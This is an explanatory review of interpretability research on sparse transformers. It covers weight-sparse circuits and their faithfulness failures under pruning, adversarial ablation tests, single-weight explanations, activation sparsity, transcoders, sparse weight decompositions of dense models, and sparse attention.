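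Commenting on Gao and colleagues' forum post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The bracket circuit suggests that scaling will be hard. Choosing between `]` and `]]` is a trivial task, but the components involved have about 1,500 edges, counting the parts removed by hand.

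## Tests of whether these circuits and weights mean what they seem to

Gao and colleagues tested the bracket circuit demandingly by using it to predict the model's mistakes, but the search for circuits requires only that a circuit be small and do well on the task's own examples. In February 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the experiment on other models and reported in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that circuits can meet both requirements while working differently from the model they came from.

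### The replication

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on simple stories. One was dense, and the others kept one weight in 64, 200 or 500. There were three tasks:

- After "when leo ran to the beach," the model has to predict "he" and not "she".
- After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", it has to choose "him" over "her", matching the first name.
- At the end of a short sentence, it has to choose between a question mark and a period.

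The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the smaller circuits don't just have fewer edges between the same number of nodes. But the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, ranging from 0.5 million to 1.4 million.

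The circuits also looked sensible. In the punctuation circuit, question words such as "do" raise the output of one attention head, and pronouns lower it. The head gives more weight to earlier words, so "do you" raises its output and "you do" lowers it.

### Four ways the circuits went wrong

Drori first tried a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the task with over 95% accuracy. Pruning doesn't change any weights, so it produced this behavior just by choosing which nodes to switch off. The ordinary pronoun task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few for something the model has no reason to have learned.

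The second problem was a missing attention pattern. In the full model, one head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit keeps this head but none of its query or key channels, so the head attends equally to all the tokens. The circuit still works because the head's value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. If the value is 1 at the name and 0 at seven other tokens, the average is 1/8, which is small but still carries the gender. A person reading this circuit would conclude that the head averages over the sentence, although in the full model it attends to the name.

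Pruning also changed what some nodes represent. In the full model, one node is positive for male names and close to zero for female names. In the pruned model, it is close to zero for male names and negative for female names. This could happen if, say, the node adds 1 for any name and subtracts 1 for a female name, and pruning removes the addition. That change is fairly mild, since the difference between male and female names stays the same. A worse case is a node in a him-or-her circuit whose activation at the last token signals the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but doesn't depend on the first name in the full model.

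The last problem appeared on new prompts. In the him-or-her examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules work equally well:

| Prompt | Correct | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | him | her |

Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender, so they must have used the second rule. The full model gets 81% of these prompts right, compared with 89% of the ordinary ones, so it can't be relying mainly on that rule. It may contain a weak version of the rule, which the rest of the model normally outweighs and which pruning isolates. Someone who studied only the circuit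 would still wrongly predict how the full model handles these prompts. Runs that differed only in their random start and the order of the examples also produced circuits that behaved completely differently on the new prompts.

### How removing nodes can build a mechanism

If a model has 10,000 nodes, the search can keep 30 of them in more than 10⁸⁷ ways. Some of these subsets will produce the right answers in ways unrelated to how the model normally gets them. Drori cites earlier work in which choosing what to mask was enough to make networks with random weights do well on vision tasks.

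A commenter on Drori's post explained how cancellation can cause this. Suppose four nodes contribute +3, +2, −4 and −1 to the score of the word "when" after a female name. In the full model these contributions sum to 0, so the model has no tendency to produce "when". A circuit that keeps only the first two nodes gives the word a score of 5. Both nodes do push toward "when", but the circuit favors the word only because it leaves out the other two.

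Penalizing circuit size makes the search even more likely to leave out nodes that work against the task, although a faithful circuit would have to include them. Removing these nodes reduces both the size penalty and the task loss.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar problem in a tool for explaining dense models. In a toy example where the true mechanism was known, the tool replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers.

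### Zeros, averages and normalization

Drori's circuits differ slightly from OpenAI's because Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues freeze them at their average. Zeros gave smaller circuits in nearly every one of Drori's comparisons, though another commenter had usually found the opposite. Drori so used zeros for the rest of the project, but now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. It is therefore unclear how often the same failures occur with OpenAI's exact method. At least one of them could, because freezing a head's queries and keys at their averages also makes its attention uniform.

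Researchers already knew that such choices affect the results. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces each removed component with whatever constant gives the lowest loss, and finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods did. These circuits are better by the usual standard, but choosing the constants this way also gives the search another way to improve a circuit's score. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examines a well-known GPT-2 circuit for the task with Mary and John, which was reported to explain 87% of the model's preference for the right name. That figure comes from ablating the heads outside the circuit, which leaves in place many connections between the circuit's own heads that aren't part of the proposed mechanism.

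Normalization also complicates these tests, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard overall size before producing its output. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the model adds 40 in a perpendicular direction. The total size is √(10² + 40²), or about 41, so after rescaling to a size of 1, the component in the direction of the right answer is 0.24. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and nothing else, that node's contribution is the whole stream, so the component after rescaling is 1, about four times what it was with all ten nodes in the full model.

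Drori tested this by recording the rescaling factors in the full model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits became much larger at the same loss. In the model with 3,072 channels, they also did better when both names had the same gender, but in the one with 1,024 channels they did worse. Fixing the normalization therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. (The settings for each search came from a separate tuning run, so some of the difference between the models may be luck.)

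### What OpenAI's paper concedes

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not "maximally faithful" and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Besides testing irrelevant nodes, causal scrubbing requires that values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. If two activations both mean "inside a nested list", swapping them shouldn't affect the answer. Their circuits pass this test for some tasks but not for others.

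They also argue that using averages is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Averages can put the model in a state it would never normally reach, but this should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That would be a good argument if the nodes were chosen at random, but the search selects the rare combinations that help, and the nonsense task shows that it can find them, at least with zeros in place of averages.

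Their other safeguard is to check that freezing a circuit's nodes damages the full model. This rules out circuits made of irrelevant parts, but not circuits that use relevant parts in the wrong way. The value channels in Drori's pronoun circuit could easily pass this check, because the full model may also need them, but with a different attention pattern.

In a related check, Drori found the 20 or so nodes whose removal hurts the full model most and counted how many were in each circuit. Every circuit did badly. But the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and seemed to have no clear meaning, so Drori suspects they mostly keep activations in their normal range and doesn't much trust this measure.

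None of this is evidence against training with sparse weights. Drori says explicitly that the results show a problem only with the pruning algorithm. The bracket circuit also has better support than most, since the unpruned model failed on long lists, as predicted from the circuit.

### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

The proposed remedy is to remove only some of the nodes outside the researcher's chosen circuit, instead of all of them at once. An adversary (another optimization process) selects the removals to maximize the loss. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit contribute +3 and −3 to the right answer's score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so ordinary pruning treats them as irrelevant. If the adversary removes only the first, the score drops by 3 and the circuit may fail. A milder version selects the removals at random.

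Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried this on a dense language model with 67 million parameters. Their units are simple pieces of the weight matrices rather than neurons, and the model uses about 10,000 of these pieces. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" for two circuits, one found with ordinary pruning and the other with random and adversarial removals.

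| Pieces in the circuit | All others removed | Others removed at random | Adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (ordinary pruning) | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 (adversarial pruning) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit captures part of the model's real computation. Some of its pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and others detect the verb. Removing one of them from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The circuit even works for "The lady lost". But it leaves out all the computation that favors other words, so it is more confident than the full model. Outperforming the full model is probably always a reason to be suspicious of a circuit.

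Random removals were not enough in this case. A circuit of 14 pieces found that way also fell below 0.0005 against the adversary.

It is less clear how strong the adversary should be. An adversary that is too strong can break a correct circuit by combining many tiny, meaningless effects from parts of the model that normally don't matter. One way to limit this is to make the adversary choose a single set of removals for a whole batch of text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't have a fully satisfying answer, and suggest requiring robustness only to removals that researchers might realistically want to make.

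The most important question for weight-sparse models is whether their circuits are still smaller than those of dense models when the search has to be faithful. Drori lists this comparison among the next steps. In the princess example, the stricter test made the circuit 25 times larger. If circuits in sparse and dense models grew by the same factor, sparse models would keep the 16-fold advantage OpenAI reported. They might even do better, since fewer connections leave fewer stray effects for an adversary to exploit, but that is a guess.

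### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) remove a single weight from the full model instead of searching for a circuit, so there is no large set of removals whose effects could cancel out. They also use ordinary text rather than a chosen task, because a weight that does one thing in a task may do something different everywhere else.

For each weight, the researchers show a language model the places where removing the weight matters most, with eight tokens of context on either side. The model then writes a short Python function to pick out those places. For example, the function might return "true" if the current token is "import" or "from". The researchers generate 100 such functions and keep the best one.

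To score a rule, they run the model with the weight switched on only where the rule holds, and again with the weight switched on only where it doesn't. Here is an example with made-up losses:

| Where the weight is on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.3400 |
| Nowhere | 2.3410 |
| Only where the rule holds | 2.3401 |
| Only where the rule does not hold | 2.3408 |

Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Recovery is the share of this damage that disappears when the weight is on only where the rule holds, so it is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010, or 0.9. Inverse is the same share when the weight is on only where the rule does not hold, so it is 1 − 0.0008/0.0010, or 0.2. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse, and the score is the worse of the two results:

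score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Here that is min(0.9, 0.8), or 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75.

A rule that is always true would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so no rule may hold at more than half of the tokens. A rule that holds at a random half of the tokens would score about 0.5.

With 100 attempts per weight, some rules will fit the original text by luck, so the winning rule must also work on new text. For their strictest measure, the robust rate, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight only if its average score across ten separate samples is reliably high enough. They tested weights from the MLP layers of four models: one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's project, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

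| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the results on one new sample. The stricter test roughly halves the rates for the sparse models and reduces those for the dense models to nearly zero. The two models from Drori's project are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories, and the sparse model's robust rate is more than six times the dense model's.

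This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. The ranking stayed the same when a different language model wrote the rules, but the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Part of the gap probably arises because each weight matters less in a dense model. Most of the model's computations are spread over many weights, so removing one has a tiny effect that is hard to tell from noise. A dense model with a low rate may therefore still have understandable parts, but single weights are the wrong place to look for them.

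Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no short description that holds up. Many of them barely affect the model, so this may not matter much. It is more worrying that, in the sparse models, only about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects have such a description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation if zero weights count as explained. This is true but not very informative, since about 99% of the weights in OpenAI's model are zero by design.

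Some weights fail only because the rules are too simple. One weight in OpenAI's quote circuit matters inside an open string, which can't be identified from the current token alone. The best rule based only on that token scored −0.98, while the best rule that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83. Even these rules can't express conditions such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the true share of weights with a simple description could be higher.

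The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. A rule might identify "import" and "from" as tokens where a weight matters, but not which next token the weight makes more likely. The weight's sign and its neuron's other connections can provide some of this information. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron responds to verbs of speech. It has positive weights that matter at words like "said" and "whispered", and negative weights that matter at "thought" and "believed", which seem to keep it from responding to verbs of thinking. But the neuron has 86 nonzero input weights, and 66 of them had effects too small to measure.

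## Transformers with sparse activations instead of sparse weights

The circuits and weights tested so far came from models with few connections. A transformer can instead keep all its connections but limit how many neurons are active at once.

A fully connected layer of eight neurons that reads from four channels and writes back to the same four has 64 weights. A weight-sparse version might leave each neuron one incoming and one outgoing weight. An activation-sparse version keeps all 64 weights but, on each input, sets all but the two largest activations to zero.

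| | Weight-sparse | Activation-sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the layer | 16 | 64 |
| Neurons active on one input | up to 8 | 2 |
| Connections of the active neurons | up to 16 | 16 |

On a single input, a person has to trace at most 16 connections in either layer. Over all inputs, the weight-sparse layer has 16 connections and the activation-sparse layer has 64. In the weight-sparse layer, a channel can never directly affect a neuron it isn't connected to. In the activation-sparse layer, every channel can affect every neuron, and which two neurons stay active depends on all 32 incoming weights.

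Activation sparsity may make up for this by giving neurons clearer meanings. The layer's output is the sum of only two neurons' outputs, so what each neuron contributes has to be specific to the input. If the layer is also very wide, fewer features have to share neurons.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a soft version of this limit. They replaced the usual activation function in the MLP with

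SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

where the softmax covers all the neurons in the layer, so large activations suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that uses one neuron survives, since (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, but a feature spread over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

On its own, this change made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalization after the function, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the spread. In a blinded test, they spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at text that strongly activated it. They found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons in modified models of up to 40 layers, compared with 35% in ordinary models. At 64 layers, the gap narrowed to 42% versus 33%.

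The normalization also restored features that SoLU had suppressed because they were spread over several neurons. SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but normalization turns both vectors into (1, 1, −1, −1). Such a feature therefore regains its size, as long as no single neuron is strongly active at the same time. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common after normalization, especially where the neuron was only weakly active.

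The blinded test could not detect this because it used only strong activations. In a later note, the researchers said they had become more pessimistic about using the test to guide the design of monosemantic models. Barez and colleagues see the result as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example with weight sparsity.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Setting the suppressed activations to exactly zero closes this loophole, because it leaves nothing to rescale. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina did this with a TopK gate, which keeps the *K* largest activations:

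MLP(*x*) = *V*_out · TopK(ReLU(*V*_in *x*))

They trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories. The MLPs were 1 to 64 times as wide as the 256-channel residual stream, with 8, 16, 32, 64 or an unlimited number of active neurons. In the main model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and 8 of them, about one in a thousand, are active at each token. The fraction of nonzero weights in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues is the same. But each neuron here still has 512 connections, 256 in and 256 out.

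To score a neuron, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the text that activated it most. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron, as half of them did. The table shows the average accuracy over 100 random neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | 0.500 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
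| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Most of the gain comes from the limit on active neurons, since the dense model of the same width does only slightly better than the narrower one. Some of the gain may come from the test, because the text that activates a neuron is probably easier to tell apart from random text when the neuron is active on only one token in a thousand. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each. One is active where a character learns a lesson at the end of a story.

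The circuits were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to reach 95% of that, and removing them cuts the probability to a fifth. Some of the eleven respond to words such as "something", others respond to a character's hunger, and others raise the scores of verbs. Over 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons, though 50 were not enough to reach the 95% target on one prompt.

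These 12 neurons are not comparable to the 12 nodes in OpenAI's quote circuit, because the quote circuit covers a whole task and includes attention channels, while each of these circuits covers one prompt and leaves the attention heads intact. Dense models can also have fairly small neuron circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in a dense model. The evidence that sparse activations make neurons easier to describe is therefore stronger than the evidence that small circuits require them.

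### Paying with width

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 models:

loss = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015

where *M* is the width of the MLP as a multiple of the residual stream. With *M* at 16, reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss from 1.43 to 1.48. To keep the loss constant, *M* has to grow by a factor of

8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3

so the layer needs about 9,300 neurons instead of 4,096. The exponents are uncertain enough that the factor could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.

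Starting from a dense model requires a larger increase in width than this factor, because a layer with 64 active neurons is already sparse. The dense model with the same loss as the main sparse model had an eighth as many neurons. The formula gives a similar ratio. If all 1,024 neurons in a dense layer count as active, reducing *K* to 8 requires about 7 times the width.

Very wide layers also have more dead neurons. When layers were 64 times as wide as the stream and 8 neurons were active, 22.9% of neurons were dead, even though the researchers restarted inactive neurons every 1,000 steps. In the main model, which has layers half as wide, 3.5% were dead.

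How much performance a model loses depends on which activations have to be sparse. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba et al., 2025) applied TopK to the hidden state passed between layers, keeping 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 values in all but the last two layers. Individual neurons responded to a narrower range of tokens. But in the larger 24-layer model, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, and accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64% to 33%. The paper describes the accuracy differences as just a few points, which its results on these questions contradict.

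Larger models may lose less performance when their activations are sparse. In *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the input to every matrix multiplication sparse, mainly to save computation. The gap to dense models grew nonlinearly with sparsity, but it narrowed as the models got larger and stayed about the same however long they trained. With softmax linear units and no extra normalization, larger models had lost more than small ones. The newer result gives some reason for optimism about scale, but a smaller gap doesn't guarantee that a large model's neurons are as easy to describe as those in a five-layer model of children's stories.

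### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used their main model to study how neurons become polysemantic. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the middle layer, which has 8,192 neurons, and it did so with a normalized squared error of 0.078.

To match the neurons, they averaged each dense neuron's activation over the tokens where a given sparse neuron was active, and then did the same in reverse. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total for each sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons for 80% of the total for each dense one. The two numbers are consistent because there are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones (20 × 8 = 160).

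One dense neuron mixed four sparse neurons with no obvious connection. They promote body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

The figure of 150 may be too high because eight sparse neurons are active at every token, and this method counts all eight towards a dense neuron's total even if that neuron copies only one. The weights give better evidence of mixing. If a dense neuron combines many sparse ones, its weights should resemble a weighted average of theirs. The cosine similarity between the two was around 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled matches.

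The method also affects the finding that sparse neurons which are often active together map to overlapping groups of dense neurons. This overlap is surprising because, in the toy account of superposition, sharing neurons does the least harm when features rarely occur together. But two sparse neurons that are active at the same tokens will have similar averages whether or not the dense layer stores them together.

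### Adding sparsity to a finished model

A transcoder reverses this experiment by turning a dense layer into a wider sparse one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives its loss as

‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output and *z* is the list of its feature activations. The first term rewards copying the MLP, and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most features inactive. A sparse autoencoder has a similar structure but reconstructs its own input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends transcoders over autoencoders trained on MLP outputs.

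Researchers usually can't check whether transcoders and autoencoders find the right features, because nobody knows what the right features are. Korznikov and colleagues tested both on their sparse model, whose neurons can serve as the right features. They trained each tool on the model's middle layer with the correct numbers of total and active features. On average, a true neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest transcoder feature and 0.46 with the closest autoencoder feature. The transcoder was clearly better, but even under these favorable conditions it did not recover the neurons exactly.

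Many transcoder features in dense models are close copies of single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and called a feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both closely matched those of one neuron. These features accounted for around half or more of all feature activations in the late layers of most models.

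The other features were less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of a Gemma model from different random starts. Even with a million features each, the two had only about 22,000 in common, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons when positive and negative activations are counted separately. They also measured how closely each transcoder's response to small input changes matched the MLP's. The similarity was about 0.3 both for all features together and for neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for the rest.

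Shabalin and Piotrowski then kept only the most active neurons of the original MLP and corrected the output with one trained matrix. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP's outputs less accurately. So a dense model's own neurons may be a better starting point than people usually think, at least when strongly active. Including weaker activations made the neurons noticeably harder to interpret than transcoder features.

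Transcoders are still better than neurons at representing rare, specific things. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

### Both kinds of sparsity at once

Gao and colleagues combined sparse weights with sparse activations. Their models keep only the quarter of activations that are largest in absolute value, both for neurons and for the values that each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. This limit is much looser than eight neurons out of 8,192. Tightening it helped at first, but beyond some point it worsened the tradeoff between capability and circuit size.

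The limit does not apply to the residual stream, whose values are rarely exactly zero. Gao and colleagues therefore measured its sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger in magnitude than the rest. A channel that is +1 or −1 equally often has a kurtosis of 1, while one that is zero 99% of the time and otherwise +10 or −10 equally often has a kurtosis of 100. Making the weights sparser raised the stream's kurtosis, so sparse weights seem to make activations sparser even without a rule that enforces it.

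Weight sparsity also let the models have more active units before features became polysemantic. This may be because a unit with few connections has fewer ways to mix features, so the limit on activations doesn't have to prevent all the mixing by itself.

### What remains hard to read

Activation sparsity leaves the global connections, which hold across all inputs, hard to read. In the main model of Korznikov and colleagues, two neighboring MLP layers have about 67 million direct virtual weights between their neurons, and almost none will be exactly zero. Only 64 of these weights link active neurons at any one token, so a person can trace one prediction, but a different token activates other neurons and needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues point out the same problem with transcoders, whose global weights between features are so noisy that researchers have to trace a circuit for each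 prompt.

The residual stream is also hard to interpret in such a model. Each layer's 8,192 neurons write to the same 256 channels, so their output directions have to overlap. In OpenAI's quote circuit, by contrast, single channels had their own meanings, and the same nine edges explained every example of the task.

Weight-sparse models have clearer connections, but their activations can be harder to explain, either because an activation's exact strength matters, as in the bracket circuit, or because a concept is spread over several nodes. Activation sparsity doesn't make strength easy to explain either. Gao and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder feature can also be active at very different strengths, so knowing when it is active only partly explains it.

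## Sparse descriptions of dense models

The models people use have dense weights, and sparse training takes so much compute that this is unlikely to change soon. Several groups have therefore tried to describe trained dense models in sparse terms. Researchers at the startup Goodfire argue that this is mostly unnecessary, because the neurons of dense models are already interpretable.

### Bridges between a dense and a sparse model

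Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse models to match an already trained dense model layer by layer. They placed a bridge, made up of an encoder and a decoder, before each attention layer and each MLP. The encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and sets all but the largest values to zero. The decoder translates them back. A bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels.

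The sparse model and its bridges learn together, and training minimizes three kinds of loss:

- the sparse model's ordinary loss on the next token
- each bridge's error in predicting one model's activations from the other's
- the difference between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid of the two models

In a hybrid, the dense model might process the text for two layers, then an encoder translates the result for the sparse model, which runs the remaining layers. A decoder handles switches from the sparse model to the dense one. If the sparse layers computed something different from the dense layers they replace, the hybrid's predictions would usually be worse.

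To test the bridges, the researchers hand-picked one node in a sparse circuit, changed its activation, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The first test used a channel that signals the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a double-quoted string and moved the channel toward its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

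The second test was less successful. Python needs a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. One channel in a second sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that start with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. Gao and colleagues gave the models code ending in `return True` and moved this channel toward its `while True` value. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the increase was less steep. The researchers interpreted this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents.

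Both tests suggest that the bridges found directions in the dense model that affect the right answer. The tests don't establish that the dense model computes the answer with the same small circuit, since it could store the quote type in a similar place but use it in a much messier way. All the models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. Bridges also still require the extra compute of sparse training. The researchers suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important behavior, such as deception or refusal.

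### Two sparse matrices for one dense one

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. Their method, SWD, approximates a dense weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones:

*W* ≈ *AB*

This puts a row of middle units between the inputs and the outputs. Each column of *A* lists what one unit reads, and each row of *B* lists where one unit writes. Here is an example with four inputs (the rows of *W*), four outputs and two middle units:

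```
            W                  A               B

   x1   2   1  -1   0        1   0
   x2   4   3   1   1   =    2   1   ×   2   1  -1   0
   x3   2   2   2   1        1   1       0   1   3   1
   x4   0   2   6   2        0   2
```

The first unit computes *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃ and writes to the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the first unit's value is 3 and the second's is 1, so the output is 3 × (2, 1, −1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3, 1), or (6, 4, 0, 1). Freezing the first unit at its average value, say 1, would change the output to (2, 2, 2, 1) without affecting the second unit's contribution. Researchers can therefore search for circuits among these units as they would among neurons.

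I chose these numbers so that the product is exact.

 For a real matrix, sparse factors can only come close, so Yan and colleagues concentrate the accuracy where the model needs it. They record the activations *h* that reach the matrix on sample text and minimize

E‖*hW* − *hAB*‖²

with a fixed number of nonzero entries in *A* and *B*. The algorithm improves *A* while holding *B* fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. Another version needs no text and simply makes *AB* as close to *W* as possible. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as *W*, it had a relative error of 0.37, compared with 0.42 for the version that uses text. But the version that uses text did less damage to the model's predictions.

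Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in Qwen3.5-27B. They compared SWD with transcoders and with the parameter pieces of Bushnaq and colleagues. SWD came close to GPT-2's original loss after a few thousand tokens, while the other methods needed about a million. When the replacements' losses differed by at most 0.001, SWD's circuits needed substantially fewer connections to pass the same tests of sufficiency and necessity, including in Qwen3.5-27B.

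SWD's units have fewer connections than transcoder features, which normally connect to every channel, but they still have many. In one experiment on GPT-2, SWD used about 767 middle units for each MLP output matrix. The original matrix has 2.4 million weights, so a decomposition that kept half that number would average about 1,500 connections per unit. A person can't interpret a unit with that many connections the way they might interpret one of OpenAI's sparse neurons.

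Some units seem to have recognizable meanings. Yan and colleagues examined six units from a circuit that chooses a number larger than another number given earlier in the text. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that every unit is monosemantic or works independently of the others.

### Replacing every matrix in GPT-2

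When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, the small errors from each replacement accumulated. They corrected this by training the nonzero entries further while keeping the zeros fixed, and compared the result with a model trained with sparse weights from the start.

| Model | Tokens of text | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWD | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
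| SWD with further training | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The token counts exclude the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, but someone studying an existing model does not need to repeat that training.

The two approaches produced circuits of broadly similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, including the one with Mary and John, removing the circuit from the model trained with sparse weights hardly lowered its score or even raised it, so the circuit failed the test of necessity. SWD's circuits passed this test on all four tasks. But the comparison is weak evidence about the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, in which one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The models here have almost a third as many nonzero weights as GPT-2's matrices, and the model trained with sparse weights had no limit on its activations.

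### Closing the links between tokens

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, leave the weights dense and make attention sparse instead. In an ordinary attention head, each token draws at least slightly on every earlier token, because softmax never produces an exact zero. Draye and colleagues add a gate for each pair of tokens, which opens with probability

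1 / (1 + e^−*q*·*k*)

where *q*·*k* is the product of query and key. A product of 4 opens the gate 98% of the time, and a product of −4 opens it 2% of the time. A closed gate sets that attention share to zero. The gates depend on the text, so this is closer to activation sparsity than to weight sparsity.

They then fine-tune a finished model to minimize

(expected number of open gates) + λ (loss − τ)

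where τ is the highest loss they will accept. Training raises λ when the loss is above τ, which gives accuracy priority, and lowers it when the loss is below τ, which allows more gates to close.

The target loss τ was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, a larger open model whose original loss was 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, with only 0.22% of attention links still active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. On the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, that is fewer than ten links per head.

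The circuits also shrank. In a task that requires repeating a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter, while the sparse version needed nine. Across the tasks and both models, the sparse versions' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The drop in heads is better evidence than the drop in links, which we would expect when nearly all links are closed.

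Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace how one transcoder feature affects another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Computing a full map of these influences took minutes instead of hours.

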